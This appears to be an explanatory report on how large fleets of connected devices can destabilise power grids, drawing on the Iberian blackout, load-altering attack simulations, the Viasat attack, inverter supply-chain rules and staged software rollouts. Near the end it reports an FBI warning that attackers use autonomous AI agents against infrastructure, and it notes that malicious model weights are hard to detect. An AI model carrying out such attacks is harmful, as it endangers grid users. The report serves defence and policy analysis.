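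*Study on the 50.2Hz problem*, a 2011 presentation by FNN, a German forum on grid technology, estimated that changing the solar systems would cost €65 million to €175 million. According to NS Energy, about 400,000 systems needed work, and other countries, including Denmark and Italy, might have to take similar measures. The German government passed the System Stability Ordinance in 2012. It covered solar plants that had started operating before 2012 and made local grid operators responsible for the changes, according to Ecolex's legal summary, *System Stability Network Ordinance* (2012).

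The repair gave older inverters different shut-off frequencies. Suppose 10 GW of inverters have shut-off frequencies spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 Hz. Each rise of 0.01 Hz then disconnects about 100 MW, and the surplus power may disappear long before most of the inverters shut off. According to pv Europe, newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, so there is no sudden drop.

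The work was slow because grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. pv magazine (2014) reported that the upgrade of some 90,000 medium-sized systems, due to be finished that May, was delayed. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt. This spared most homeowners the trouble, but it was safe only as long as those small systems together could not cause a serious shortage.

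A second common setting was then found at 49.5 Hz. Wind turbines and other small power plants would disconnect when the frequency fell to this level, immediately worsening an existing shortage. Germany's economics ministry, in *Grid-related ancillary services*, put their capacity at 27 GW and warned of a possible complete power failure. About 21,000 plants needed new settings, far fewer than in the 50.2 Hz problem, so the number of devices would have been a poor guide to the risk.

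None of these inverters used AI, but AI-controlled devices can also fail together if they share a safety limit. If a million home batteries protect themselves by switching off at exactly the same voltage or frequency, they can upset the grid even if their learned models choose well when to charge.

### Small solar inverters in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. The grid operators' association ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. They found several causes. The main problem was Spain's control of voltage, but small solar inverters also contributed.

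Voltage is like electrical pressure. Grid operators control it largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing lasting work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to prevent damage.

Spain's grid had little margin for high voltage that day. Its rules let the high-voltage network run at up to 435 kV at times but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same level, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Many wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did less to hold the voltage down when their output fell. Operators had other equipment that could absorb reactive power, but they had to switch that equipment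 by hand.

Two episodes of oscillation had also disturbed the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting power lines, but these measures raised the voltage. The collapse itself took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Change in Spain | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected | 208 MW |
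| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rose | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off generators | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected | 928 MW |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant mainly for falling frequency and could not stop a collapse that excess voltage had started.

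When a home's rooftop solar panels disconnect (third row of the table), the home draws its power from the grid instead, which looks like a rise in demand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's summary for the press, describes how this could push voltage higher. More power flowed down to the local networks, which reduced the load on some transmission lines, and a lightly loaded line tends to have higher voltage.

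It is uncertain how much of the 317 MW came from solar power. In its first report, in October 2025, the panel said the change might be rooftop systems disconnecting, a real increase in demand, or both, according to Modern Power Systems. The final report attributes part of it to small solar systems. The best evidence came from two inverter manufacturers that volunteered their data, which showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose. Local grid operators had no production data for generators below 1 MW, according to pv magazine, and without more complete records the panel could not explain some of the disconnections.

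Even if the whole 317 MW had been solar, it would have been just under a third of the changes before the Granada transformer tripped and about a tenth of all those in the table. Megawatts are only a rough guide to the effect on voltage, but these shares make it hard to accept Power Magazine's statement that small-scale generation played a "massive" role. It seems fairer to say that rooftop systems helped push a weak grid towards the first big disconnection, and larger plants caused most of the damage afterwards. Some of the large plants also had settings problems, disconnecting at voltages below the limits in the rules or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

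UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. It also quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have fallen out of step with Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values", which counts against another popular explanation, low inertia.

*Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026) puts more emphasis on the oscillations. Kritzinger, who works at the think tank Agora Energiewende, describes them as a feedback loop between the controls of many electronic devices, which can arise even when none of the devices malfunctions. Such feedback loops are a real danger for large fleets of batteries and chargers, and researchers don't yet understand them well. But the panel concluded that the oscillations helped create the conditions for the blackout rather than directly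 causing it, and it called ineffective voltage control the key phenomenon.

Small inverters could still matter more in a future incident. Enlit reports that many of them disconnected even while the transmission voltage was within its accepted range, and that their reconnection time affected how much generation was missing. The panel recommended that new small solar systems be able to stay connected during short periods of high voltage. It also asked grid operators and manufacturers to urgently investigate how existing systems behave, because the operators could neither see nor control most of them.

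## What could an intruder do with control of many high-power devices?

An intruder with control of many high-power devices could suddenly raise or lower electricity demand. In published simulations, the results range from a small dip in grid frequency to a blackout, and much of the difference comes from how researchers model the grid's automatic protections. No one is publicly known to have blacked out a real grid this way.

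An intruder could switch the devices on or off to change demand on the power grid, which researchers call a load-altering attack. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maleki, Pan and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2011. The devices in simulations of these attacks don't run an AI model, since they only need to switch on or off. The results still apply to a fleet with a shared model, because a grid reacts to a change in demand the same way whatever its cause.

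### Two simulations with different endings

An intruder who takes over many internet-connected devices can command them together as a botnet. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated a botnet of air conditioners, heaters and similar appliances, and concluded that it could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts.

Two of their results led to a dispute. In a small test model with three generators and nine nodes (the points where power lines meet), a 30% rise in demand caused every generator to disconnect. In a model of the Polish grid with 3,120 nodes, a 1% rise caused 263 line failures and outages for 86% of demand.

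In the small model, the blackout happened because demand exceeded supply by so much that the frequency collapsed, and the generators disconnected to avoid damage. In the Polish model, the generators could supply the extra power, but it overloaded some transmission lines. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. The grid's operator asked them not to name it. Their simulation included more of the equipment that protects a grid, and none of the simulated attacks caused a system-wide blackout.

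| Sudden change in demand | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 1% rise | No protections activated and no additional lines overloaded |
| 10% rise | Load shedding disconnected 5% of demand |
| 30% rise | Load shedding disconnected up to 25% of demand, and the grid began to split into regions |
| 30% fall | A quarter of generation disconnected, then the frequency settled near its normal value |

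According to the paper, the 10% rise is equivalent to controlling more than eight million air conditioners. Because the original attacks hadn't caused a blackout, Huang and colleagues also tried variations intended to strain the grid more, but these didn't cause one either.

### Which assumptions made the difference

Load shedding made the clearest difference. As the frequency falls through a series of thresholds, relays automatically disconnect 5%, then 15%, then 25% of demand, sparing hospitals and other critical customers. Soltan and colleagues had left this out of their frequency simulation. Huang and colleagues tested its effect by raising demand by 15% in the nine-node model. Without load shedding, all three generators disconnected and the grid blacked out. With it, relays disconnected 15% of demand, the frequency recovered and every generator stayed connected. This is strong evidence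 that load shedding prevented the blackout, because the grid and the rise in demand were the same in both tests.

The 2018 study had also simulated frequency and line overloads separately, on different grids, so neither simulation could affect the other. Huang and colleagues linked the two in a program that first calculated how the frequency and the generators would respond, then used the result to calculate the flow on each line. If any equipment disconnected, the program repeated these steps from the new state until nothing else disconnected. In the nine-node test, the rise in demand overloaded one line, but load shedding soon brought the flow back below the line's limit. A simulation of line flows alone would have counted that line as lost.

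The studies also treated overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as its calculated flow exceeded its rated capacity. This probably exaggerates cascades, because a real line can usually carry too much power for a while, although it heats up and sags. Its relay disconnects it only after a delay, which is longer for smaller overloads. Huang and colleagues later modelled this delay, but their relays never tripped at currents below twice the line's limit. Their model could therefore miss some cascades, since a sagging line can touch a tree and fail without its overload relay tripping.

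Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could bring down the Polish model. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must survive the sudden loss of its largest power station, which has a similar effect on the balance between supply and demand. They argue that a 1% rise is usually smaller than such losses, or not much larger, so the model probably did not meet the rule. The comparison isn't exact, because extra demand and a lost power station change the flows on individual lines in different ways. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 86% figure as typical. When Soltan and colleagues repeated the figure in 2019, they said it applied to certain scenarios.

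More detailed modelling also revealed a risk that some earlier research could not have found. That research represented all of a grid's generators as one large machine, which can't fall out of step with itself. Huang and colleagues modelled each generator and found that a 30% rise in demand could make parts of the grid run at different frequencies. A grid split this way may still supply most of its customers, but it is more vulnerable to the next fault.

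The 30% fall shows the value of varied settings. The generators disconnected at different times because their protections had different thresholds and delays, and once enough had disconnected, the rest stayed connected. Germany's repair of the 50.2 Hz problem relied on the same effect. Much of the disconnected generation was wind power that supplied no inertia, so the grid kept more of the inertia it needed to withstand another disturbance. The paper suggests deliberately including such generators in this protection.

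### How reassuring is the second study?

Huang and colleagues' simulation is a better guide to a well-run grid, but it covers only the first moments after a change in demand. In the 30% case, the regions' frequencies had stopped drifting apart but had not come back together when the simulation ended. The paper therefore says that the protections prevent an immediate failure and that operators might need to do more later.

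The simulation also assumes that protective equipment works as intended. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that misconfigured equipment has contributed to real blackouts. Misconfigured equipment also contributed to the 2025 blackout in Spain. Later work found that the simulation's reassuring result also depends on how much the attacker knows about the grid.

Even when load shedding succeeds, people lose power without warning. In the 10% case, about one customer in twenty would be cut off to protect the rest. Restoring their power could take a relatively long time because the grid operator has to coordinate with transmission and distribution companies.

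Maleki and colleagues' survey takes a similar view of the dispute. They accept that grid protections can prevent large cascades, but note that a sudden rise in demand could still cause power cuts or break a grid into islands. They also cite research on seven American cities during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand was unusually low, and a related study of grids with little inertia. Frequency swings were larger in both cases.

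Studies of these attacks often assume that the attacker knows everything about the grid and that the operator does nothing in response. These assumptions help identify the worst damage a grid might suffer in principle, but they give little indication of how likely that damage is. Maleki and colleagues point out that no real attacker could observe the whole system.

None of the real incidents in the survey is known to have disturbed a grid, so the evidence on whether hackers could disturb one still comes from simulations. Hackers made car chargers display pornography in Britain and political messages near Moscow, where they also disabled some chargers. One charger model was withdrawn from sale in Britain over fears that hackers could use it to attack the grid.

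An intruder could also cause economic harm without causing a blackout. The 2018 study found that false demand could raise operating costs, benefiting a few utilities, and the survey describes later simulations in which false demand raised market prices. There is much less research on how markets might respond.

### Detecting an attack and responding to it

One way to detect an attack is to compare the grid's measured frequency with the predictions of a physical model. The model has to be accurate, which becomes harder to achieve as more kinds of equipment connect to the grid. Another way is to train a neural network to recognise unusual patterns in electricity use. This needs less knowledge of the grid, but a real attack may look unlike anything in the training data, and an intruder might be able to make the network give wrong results. Some researchers combine the two approaches.

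After detecting an attack, an operator could draw power from batteries and solar inverters or change how electric cars charge. These devices can respond quickly, but they are also connected in large fleets, so the operator would need to be sure the intruder didn't control them too.

One proposed defence would work even if the internet and mobile networks were down. A very large electricity user, such as an aluminium smelter, would vary its demand slightly to send a coded message through the grid frequency. The message could signal compromised appliances to disconnect. The appliances would presumably need receivers that the intruder could not switch off.

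### What it costs to keep spare room on the lines

Soltan, Mittal and Poor, who also wrote the 2018 study, proposed a defence that doesn't require securing any appliances. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (2019) suggests running the grid so that its lines always have room for a sudden change in demand.

Normally, a grid operator chooses how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost and no line exceeds its limit. If f is the planned flow on a line and F is its limit, the operator needs

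|f| ≤ F.

Now suppose that an intruder could raise or lower demand at every node by up to a fraction α. If Δ is the most that the flow on this line could change as a result, including the generators' automatic response, the operator needs

|f| + Δ ≤ F.

For example, if the line can carry 500 MW and an attack could add up to 40 MW, the operator would plan for no more than 460 MW, which may require using a more expensive generator elsewhere. The calculation is difficult because Δ depends on each generator's spare capacity, which depends on the plan.

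Soltan and colleagues developed two methods, SAFE and IMMUNE. SAFE finds a plan in a single calculation. IMMUNE starts with the cheapest plan, checks which lines an attack could overload, lowers the permitted flow on those lines and repeats until an attack could no longer overload any line. IMMUNE takes longer but usually finds a cheaper plan. The table shows how much each method added to hourly generating costs in a standard 39-node test grid.

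| Change in demand the grid can withstand | Extra cost with SAFE | Extra cost with IMMUNE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 8% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 9% | No solution found | 5.3% |

These percentages come from the paper's hourly costs. Its summary gives 2% for IMMUNE at an 8% change, which is slightly too low. The first few percentage points of protection are cheap, but the cost then rises quickly. An operator would pay it every hour, even if no one attacked, so it might make more sense to keep the full margin only when the threat seems unusually high.

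A cheaper option is to let lines overload briefly and then adjust the generators to relieve them. The operator would have to check in advance that this would work for any change in demand up to a chosen size. Soltan and colleagues propose making this a formal standard, similar to the N-1 rule. A grid would meet it if the operator could either prevent the overloads or clear them soon afterwards.

The largest change a grid can withstand varies widely between test models. In one 14-node grid, the limit was either 21% or 115% of demand, depending on how the researchers filled in missing line capacities. Results from a test grid could therefore be badly misleading, and an operator would need to run the calculation on its own network.

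The costs in the table cover only line overloads. An operator also needs enough inertia and reserve to protect the frequency, which may cost more. The equations also leave out changes in voltage, so a plan that satisfies them could still be vulnerable to a collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal.

### One break-in, tens of thousands of modems

All these studies assume that an intruder already controls some share of demand. The difficulty of gaining that control depends partly on how many devices are managed through the same vendor account or update server. In the well-documented 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, one break-in disabled a large fleet of devices, although these were modems, which use little power.

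On 24 February 2022, an intruder entered the network that technicians used to manage home modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect, and tens of thousands went offline across Europe. Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had used the normal update process or tampered with the modems' software.

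The UK government blamed Russia for the cyberattack in *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*. The United States and the EU also blamed Russia. Blinken (2022) said in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* that the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian military command and that its effects spilled over into other countries.

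Enercon, a German maker of wind turbines, was one of the companies affected. It lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 GW, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept running. Enercon said in a statement published by evwind.es that they had switched to automatic mode and could regulate themselves, so the outage affected only communication with its service staff.

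The intruder had demonstrated control of the modems, but there is no public evidence that it controlled the turbines. The power system lost supervision of the turbines, but Enercon reported no loss of electricity. The harm could have been worse if the turbines had needed a constant connection to operate, as some robotaxis in Wuhan may have. Repairs were slow. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected just over 95% of the turbines, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

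A factory reset could restore the modems. Viasat repaired some over the air but also shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, because that was often the quickest way to get customers back online. CrowdStrike's customers faced a similar problem two years later.

### Solar inverters: possible access, no known blackout

Governments worry that something similar could happen to solar inverters, which do affect how much power reaches the grid. Many can receive commands and new software over the internet. The International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that an intruder could break into an inverter directly, use a hidden means of access built in at the factory, or put malicious software in a manufacturer's update. The agency describes these as possibilities and cites no case in which they caused a blackout.

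Europe's inverters depend on a few companies. In 2023, seven manufacturers could each remotely alter the output of more than 10 GW of solar capacity, according to pv magazine. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC, 2025) says two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, can remotely access 168 GW of capacity in Europe. The council represents their European competitors, so it has a commercial interest in the issue, but it attributes the figure to the consultancy DNV. Reuters reports that Europe has more than 200 GW of Chinese-made inverters.

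These figures do not show how much an intruder could control with one stolen account. The 200 GW total covers all Chinese manufacturers, and some of the inverters may not be online. Nearly 70% of home and commercial solar systems have an internet connection, according to pv magazine. A manufacturer might also divide its fleet among separate servers and accounts, so that a break-in reached only part of it. Solar panels produce their full capacity only in strong sunshine, so the power an intruder could affect at a given moment is usually much less. Still, seven companies have more than 10 GW each, and that much shared access is worrying even if the true exposure is several times smaller.

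When the European Commission announced restrictions on inverters in 2026, a spokesperson said its assessments had confirmed the threat and that a remote shutdown could lead to "countrywide blackouts". The Commission was judging what someone could do with the access, not accusing a manufacturer of having done it.

The restrictions bar EU funding for solar and battery projects that use inverters from countries the Commission considers high-risk. The IEA lists these as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and notes that only China is a major supplier. The rules took effect for grid-connected projects in November 2026, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that the EU presents the rules as an economic security measure, and that suppliers from trusted partners such as Japan and South Korea remain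 eligible. China's commerce ministry has strongly criticised the rules. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would target particular companies rather than whole countries.

Changing suppliers would add fairly little to the cost of most projects. The IEA estimates that a large solar farm would cost just under 2% more with an inverter from a company outside the high-risk countries. For small systems on homes and businesses, the increase would be about 3% to 4% with one common type of inverter and around 20% with others. But the funding rules do not cover inverters already installed, and the agency expects that most rooftop systems will not be covered either.

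The restrictions make it less likely that a foreign government could order a manufacturer to misuse its access, but they do much less to protect against an intruder who breaks into a trusted manufacturer's network. The attack on Viasat, an American company, was closer to the second case. Lithuania's rules address both risks better because they restrict remote control of the inverters themselves. The rules have applied since May 2025, and a year later Lithuania extended them to existing installations, some of which need new equipment to comply.

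### When the update itself is malicious

A malicious update would reach devices the same way CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Checking the update's signature won't keep it out if the intruder controls the maker's signing process. Signature checks also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Viasat's modems, because the intruder used management commands instead of an update.

AI models could make a malicious update harder to recognise. A programmer reviewing ordinary code might notice an instruction that shouldn't be there, but model weights contain no readable instructions, and a large difference between two versions would not be suspicious in itself. None of the cases described here involved altered weights, but a fleet operator would need to protect the training process and the stored model as carefully as its program code.

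### Attacks on energy companies and the use of AI

Attackers have already tried to damage energy equipment at many sites at once. On 29 December 2025, coordinated cyberattacks hit several Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 customers. European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks* reports that the attacks did not interrupt the electricity supply and that experts suspected links to Russian intelligence. *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by Poland's national computer-security team, CERT Polska, later revealed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat-and-power plant that month. The report called the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

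The attacks in Poland showed that intruders could gain access and intended to cause damage, but they targeted power plants and energy sites, not home appliances. They therefore give no direct evidence of what a large change in household demand would do. However, they make it harder to dismiss the danger by arguing that nobody would want to attack a power system.

AI tools may make such break-ins more common. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the tools as AI agents that automate attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving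 automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations.

The FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they targeted. Skinner warns of easier break-ins and stolen data, not of power cuts or the takeover of a device fleet. AI assistance would not change how a grid responds to a given loss or surge of demand, so the simulations still apply. But if AI lets attackers try many more break-ins for the same effort, a manufacturer with remote access to gigawatts of equipment will face more attempts to break into the network that controls it.

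## How far do staged rollouts limit a bad update?

A staged rollout can contain a fault that appears soon after installation, because only a small group of devices has the new version at that point. It is much weaker against rare faults, and it can miss a fault if the trigger doesn't occur during the trial. Makers can catch some of these faults by testing a new AI model on recorded or simulated events before it controls any devices.

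### The procedure

Much of the published guidance on staged rollouts comes from companies that run web services. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for reliability engineers, describes a trial in which a small group gets the new version and the rest serve as a comparison. Engineers call the small group the canary, after the birds miners used to detect dangerous gas.

The first group to get an update should resemble the whole fleet. A heat-pump maker that tries new software only in its employees' homes may learn little about older buildings. The trial must also last long enough to cover the devices' normal work. Google warns that a trial at a quiet time of day can miss faults that appear only under heavy load. For slow jobs such as video encoding, it recommends a trial at least as long as one job. By the same reasoning, a home battery needs at least a full day of charging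 and discharging, and a new heating model may need a cold spell.

Before the trial, engineers choose what to measure and how much change they will accept. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, chosen for how well they indicate problems users would notice. If the limits are too strict, frequent false alarms may lead engineers to ignore the results. The old and new versions should run at the same time, because if one ran on a Thursday and the other on the following weekend, engineers couldn't separate the effect of the update from that of the weekend. Engineers also need separate figures for each version. If 5% of requests go to a new version that fails on 20% of them, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to overlook.

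If the new version passes, the release system sends it to progressively larger groups. The early stages can reveal obvious problems such as crashes, while the later ones have enough devices to measure smaller changes. If a measure crosses its limit, the system should automatically stop the rollout and either restore the previous version or call an engineer.

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates that such trials can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That estimate is for web services, where engineers can often restore the old version within minutes. But a car in an underground garage or a heat pump with a broken internet connection may not receive the command to restore it.

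### What CrowdStrike changed

After its July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began sending new threat patterns to progressively larger groups of computers, called rings. After each ring, it waits and checks for crashes, false alarms and slower performance before sending the update further. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told Congress that the company can now withdraw a change before it reaches more computers, SecurityWeek reported.

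CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) says customers can now also set separate schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or keep a computer on a particular version of the patterns. The company also says its sensor can now detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to a safe mode without human help. If this works as described, it would avoid much of the manual repair that followed the outage.

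Rings would have worked well against the July fault, which crashed computers soon after they received the file. With a first ring of 10,000 computers, CrowdStrike would have noticed the fault within minutes and could have limited the crashes to that ring, about 0.1% of the 8.5 million machines affected. But a crashed computer stops sending reports, so the release system would have had to treat missing reports as a warning.

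### How many devices, and for how long?

The chance of catching a rarer fault depends on the number of devices in the trial multiplied by its length. Suppose that a fault strikes each device independently at a rate of λ failures per day. A trial of n devices over t days will produce at least one failure with probability

1 − e^(−λnt).

The table gives the result for a fault that appears once per 100,000 device-days. Such a fault would cause about ten failures a day in a fleet of a million devices.

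| Devices in the trial | Days | Device-days | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 300,000 | 95% |

A three-day trial on 10,000 devices would therefore miss this fault about three times in four. Watching the same devices for a month is as informative as watching ten times as many for three days, and leaves fewer to repair if something goes wrong. However, everyone else waits longer for the update.

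These percentages assume that engineers recognise the first failure as a new problem. That is reasonable if a car drives into a closed lane, but not if a heat pump stops for an hour, because heat pumps sometimes do that anyway. Suppose that ordinary stoppages occur once per 1,000 device-days and the fault adds one more per 100,000. In 300,000 device-days, there would be about 300 ordinary stoppages, with a standard deviation of about 17, and three extra ones. Even if engineers knew the ordinary rate exactly, they would need about 90 million device-days for the increase to reach three standard deviations. A million devices would take three months to accumulate that many.

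Waymo's school-bus fault gives a rough idea of the odds that a staged rollout would catch a fault in a real fleet. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault over some 50 days of wide deployment on about 3,000 cars, or about one per 13,000 car-days. Nearly four weeks passed between the release and wide deployment. If 300 cars, a tenth of the fleet, had used the release throughout that time, the chance of even one citation would have been about 45%, so the trial could easily have ended without a warning.

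### When more devices don't help

The formula fails if the trigger reaches many devices at once. Suppose a blackout large enough to overwhelm a robotaxi company's remote staff, like the one in San Francisco, hits a given city once every two years on average. A three-day trial in that city has about a 0.4% chance of including one, whether it involves ten cars or a thousand. Spreading the trial over 20 cities raises the chance to about 8%, if their blackouts are unrelated. A trial in June won't reveal a failure triggered by snow, however many cars it includes.

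Other faults appear only after a large share of the fleet has the update. Take the earlier example of 800 cars whose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, and suppose that a new model makes a car ask for help every 40 minutes instead of every four hours. With the model in a tenth of the cars, the staff would receive about five requests a minute and answer them promptly. The queue would start to grow only once more than 40% of the cars had the update. Waiting times would look normal until then, but engineers could detect the problem in the first group by counting requests per car, which would have risen sixfold.

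Shared prices can hide a fault in the same way. In the *PowerMarketJax* simulation, a fixed battery schedule paid off for one household but lost money once nearly a fifth of the 1,200 households followed it. A trial in 60 homes would probably have looked like a success. To catch this, engineers would need to simulate the whole fleet following the new model's choices and how those choices affect the price.

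The new version can also harm devices that don't have it. An updated car that stops at a junction delays the cars behind it, so the updated group and the comparison group might both get worse, and the difference between them might stay small. Google therefore recommends checking results against fixed limits as well as against the comparison group.

### Testing a model before it takes control

Engineers can safely test a new model through silent running, often called shadow mode. The new model receives the same sensor data as the old one, but only the old one controls the device. Engineers record what the new model would have done and compare it with what the old one did. Google describes a similar method for web services, in which new software receives a copy of each request and its answers are discarded.

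Silent running can involve the whole fleet at once if the devices have enough spare computing power. A million devices would provide three million device-days in three days, so a fault that occurs once per 100,000 device-days would appear about 30 times. Silent running should work well for errors like the school-bus fault. The old software would keep the car waiting beside the bus while the new software planned to move, and the recording would show the disagreement.

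Engineers must still find that disagreement among many harmless ones. If each of 3,000 cars makes one important decision a minute for 12 hours a day, the fleet makes about 2.2 million a day. Even if the models disagree on only 0.1% of them, engineers would have more than 2,000 cases to review each day. They would probably need an automatic filter, which could also make mistakes.

Silent running also can't show what would have happened if the new model had been in control. If the new model would have braked but the old one keeps driving, the next camera image shows a situation that the new model would have avoided. Mistakes that develop over several seconds may therefore never appear. The method doesn't test the new model's effect on other drivers or on electricity prices either, because the devices don't carry out the new model's commands.

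Replay tests run a new model on recordings of past events, and a simulator takes over when the model makes a different choice from the one recorded. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo estimates a release's collision rate partly by simulating altered versions of collisions and near-collisions it recorded earlier. Replay is especially useful for shared triggers such as a citywide blackout. Once a fleet has recorded one, engineers can test every later model on it. They need to keep some recordings out of training, however, because a model may do well on events it has learned from and badly on similar ones.

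A simulator can also create events that the fleet has never encountered. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes Waymo describing a simulator based on Genie 3, which learned from a very large collection of videos. The simulator generates artificial camera and lidar data, and Waymo says it can explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". This is the company's own claim, but simulation addresses the right problem, since waiting for rare events on the road is slow and dangerous.

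Even a realistic simulator can miss a fault if nobody runs the right test. Google similarly warns that artificial traffic can miss faults that occur only during events its designers left out. To reproduce the San Francisco stoppage, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars and the people answering the cars' requests, as well as a dark traffic light.

### How Waymo says it releases new software

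Waymo's release process is unusually well documented, though nearly all of the information comes from Waymo itself. Favarò and colleagues, who work there, list 12 criteria for approving a release. Engineers compare the release's predicted collision rate with that of human drivers, and they check how often cars might break traffic rules or get stranded. Each criterion has its own specialists, who report to a committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation to a Safety Board.

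The board can also spread the rollout over time, vary it by city and limit the miles the fleet may drive. A mileage limit directly restricts the harm from an unknown fault. If a release would cause one serious crash per million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles leaves about a 10% chance of such a crash before the next review. Waymo also monitors the cars more closely at the start to check whether they behave as predicted.

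Peña (2026) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony* that Waymo issues no software updates without this review. Peña is the company's chief safety officer and sits on the board with the chief product officer and one of the co-chief executives. The testing company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's method of arguing that its cars are safe and found that the method follows industry standards. The audit is useful outside evidence about the method, but it doesn't show that a particular release is safe.

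Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how many cars receive a release first or what result would stop it. They report that a single event has blocked a deployment. But if the August 2025 release went through the process that Peña described, neither the reviews nor the gradual rollout kept the school-bus fault from reaching the fleet.

Repairing that fault was also harder than sending one corrected update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that the update it completed on 17 November made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district counted five more incidents that month after an earlier attempted fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, later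 acknowledged that the software release was not a total fix because each encounter with a bus is different.

The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is examining the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes a case in which a car stopped correctly, but its software became less certain of that decision after other vehicles passed the bus. The car sent a query to a remote worker to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Testing the driving model alone would miss this kind of error.

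Waymo restricted freeway driving twice because of its construction-zone fault. It imposed the first restriction in April 2026 and lifted it after making operational changes meant to help the cars recognise closures. These changes did not prevent the seven incidents in May, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to NHTSA, the company began sending out corrected software on 16 June, reopened some freeway service on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. Waymo could reasonably be cautious and take two weeks over the rollout because the restriction had already removed most of the danger. But the May incidents show that a restriction can be lifted too early.

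### When a security fix can't wait

The strongest argument for a fast rollout is that hackers may attack devices while their owners wait for a fix. The Update Framework is a widely used method of protecting updates, and *Security*, part of its documentation, requires a secure system to detect new updates promptly. CrowdStrike had the same concern when it built its fast channel for threat patterns.

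A simple comparison shows when waiting makes sense. Let b be the probability that an update is bad enough to disable every device that installs it, and h the daily probability that hackers break into a device without the update. Sending the update everywhere at once disables an expected share b of the fleet. Waiting d days for a trial exposes an expected share of about h × d to hackers. If the trial would catch the fault and the two harms are equally serious, waiting is better when

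b > h × d.

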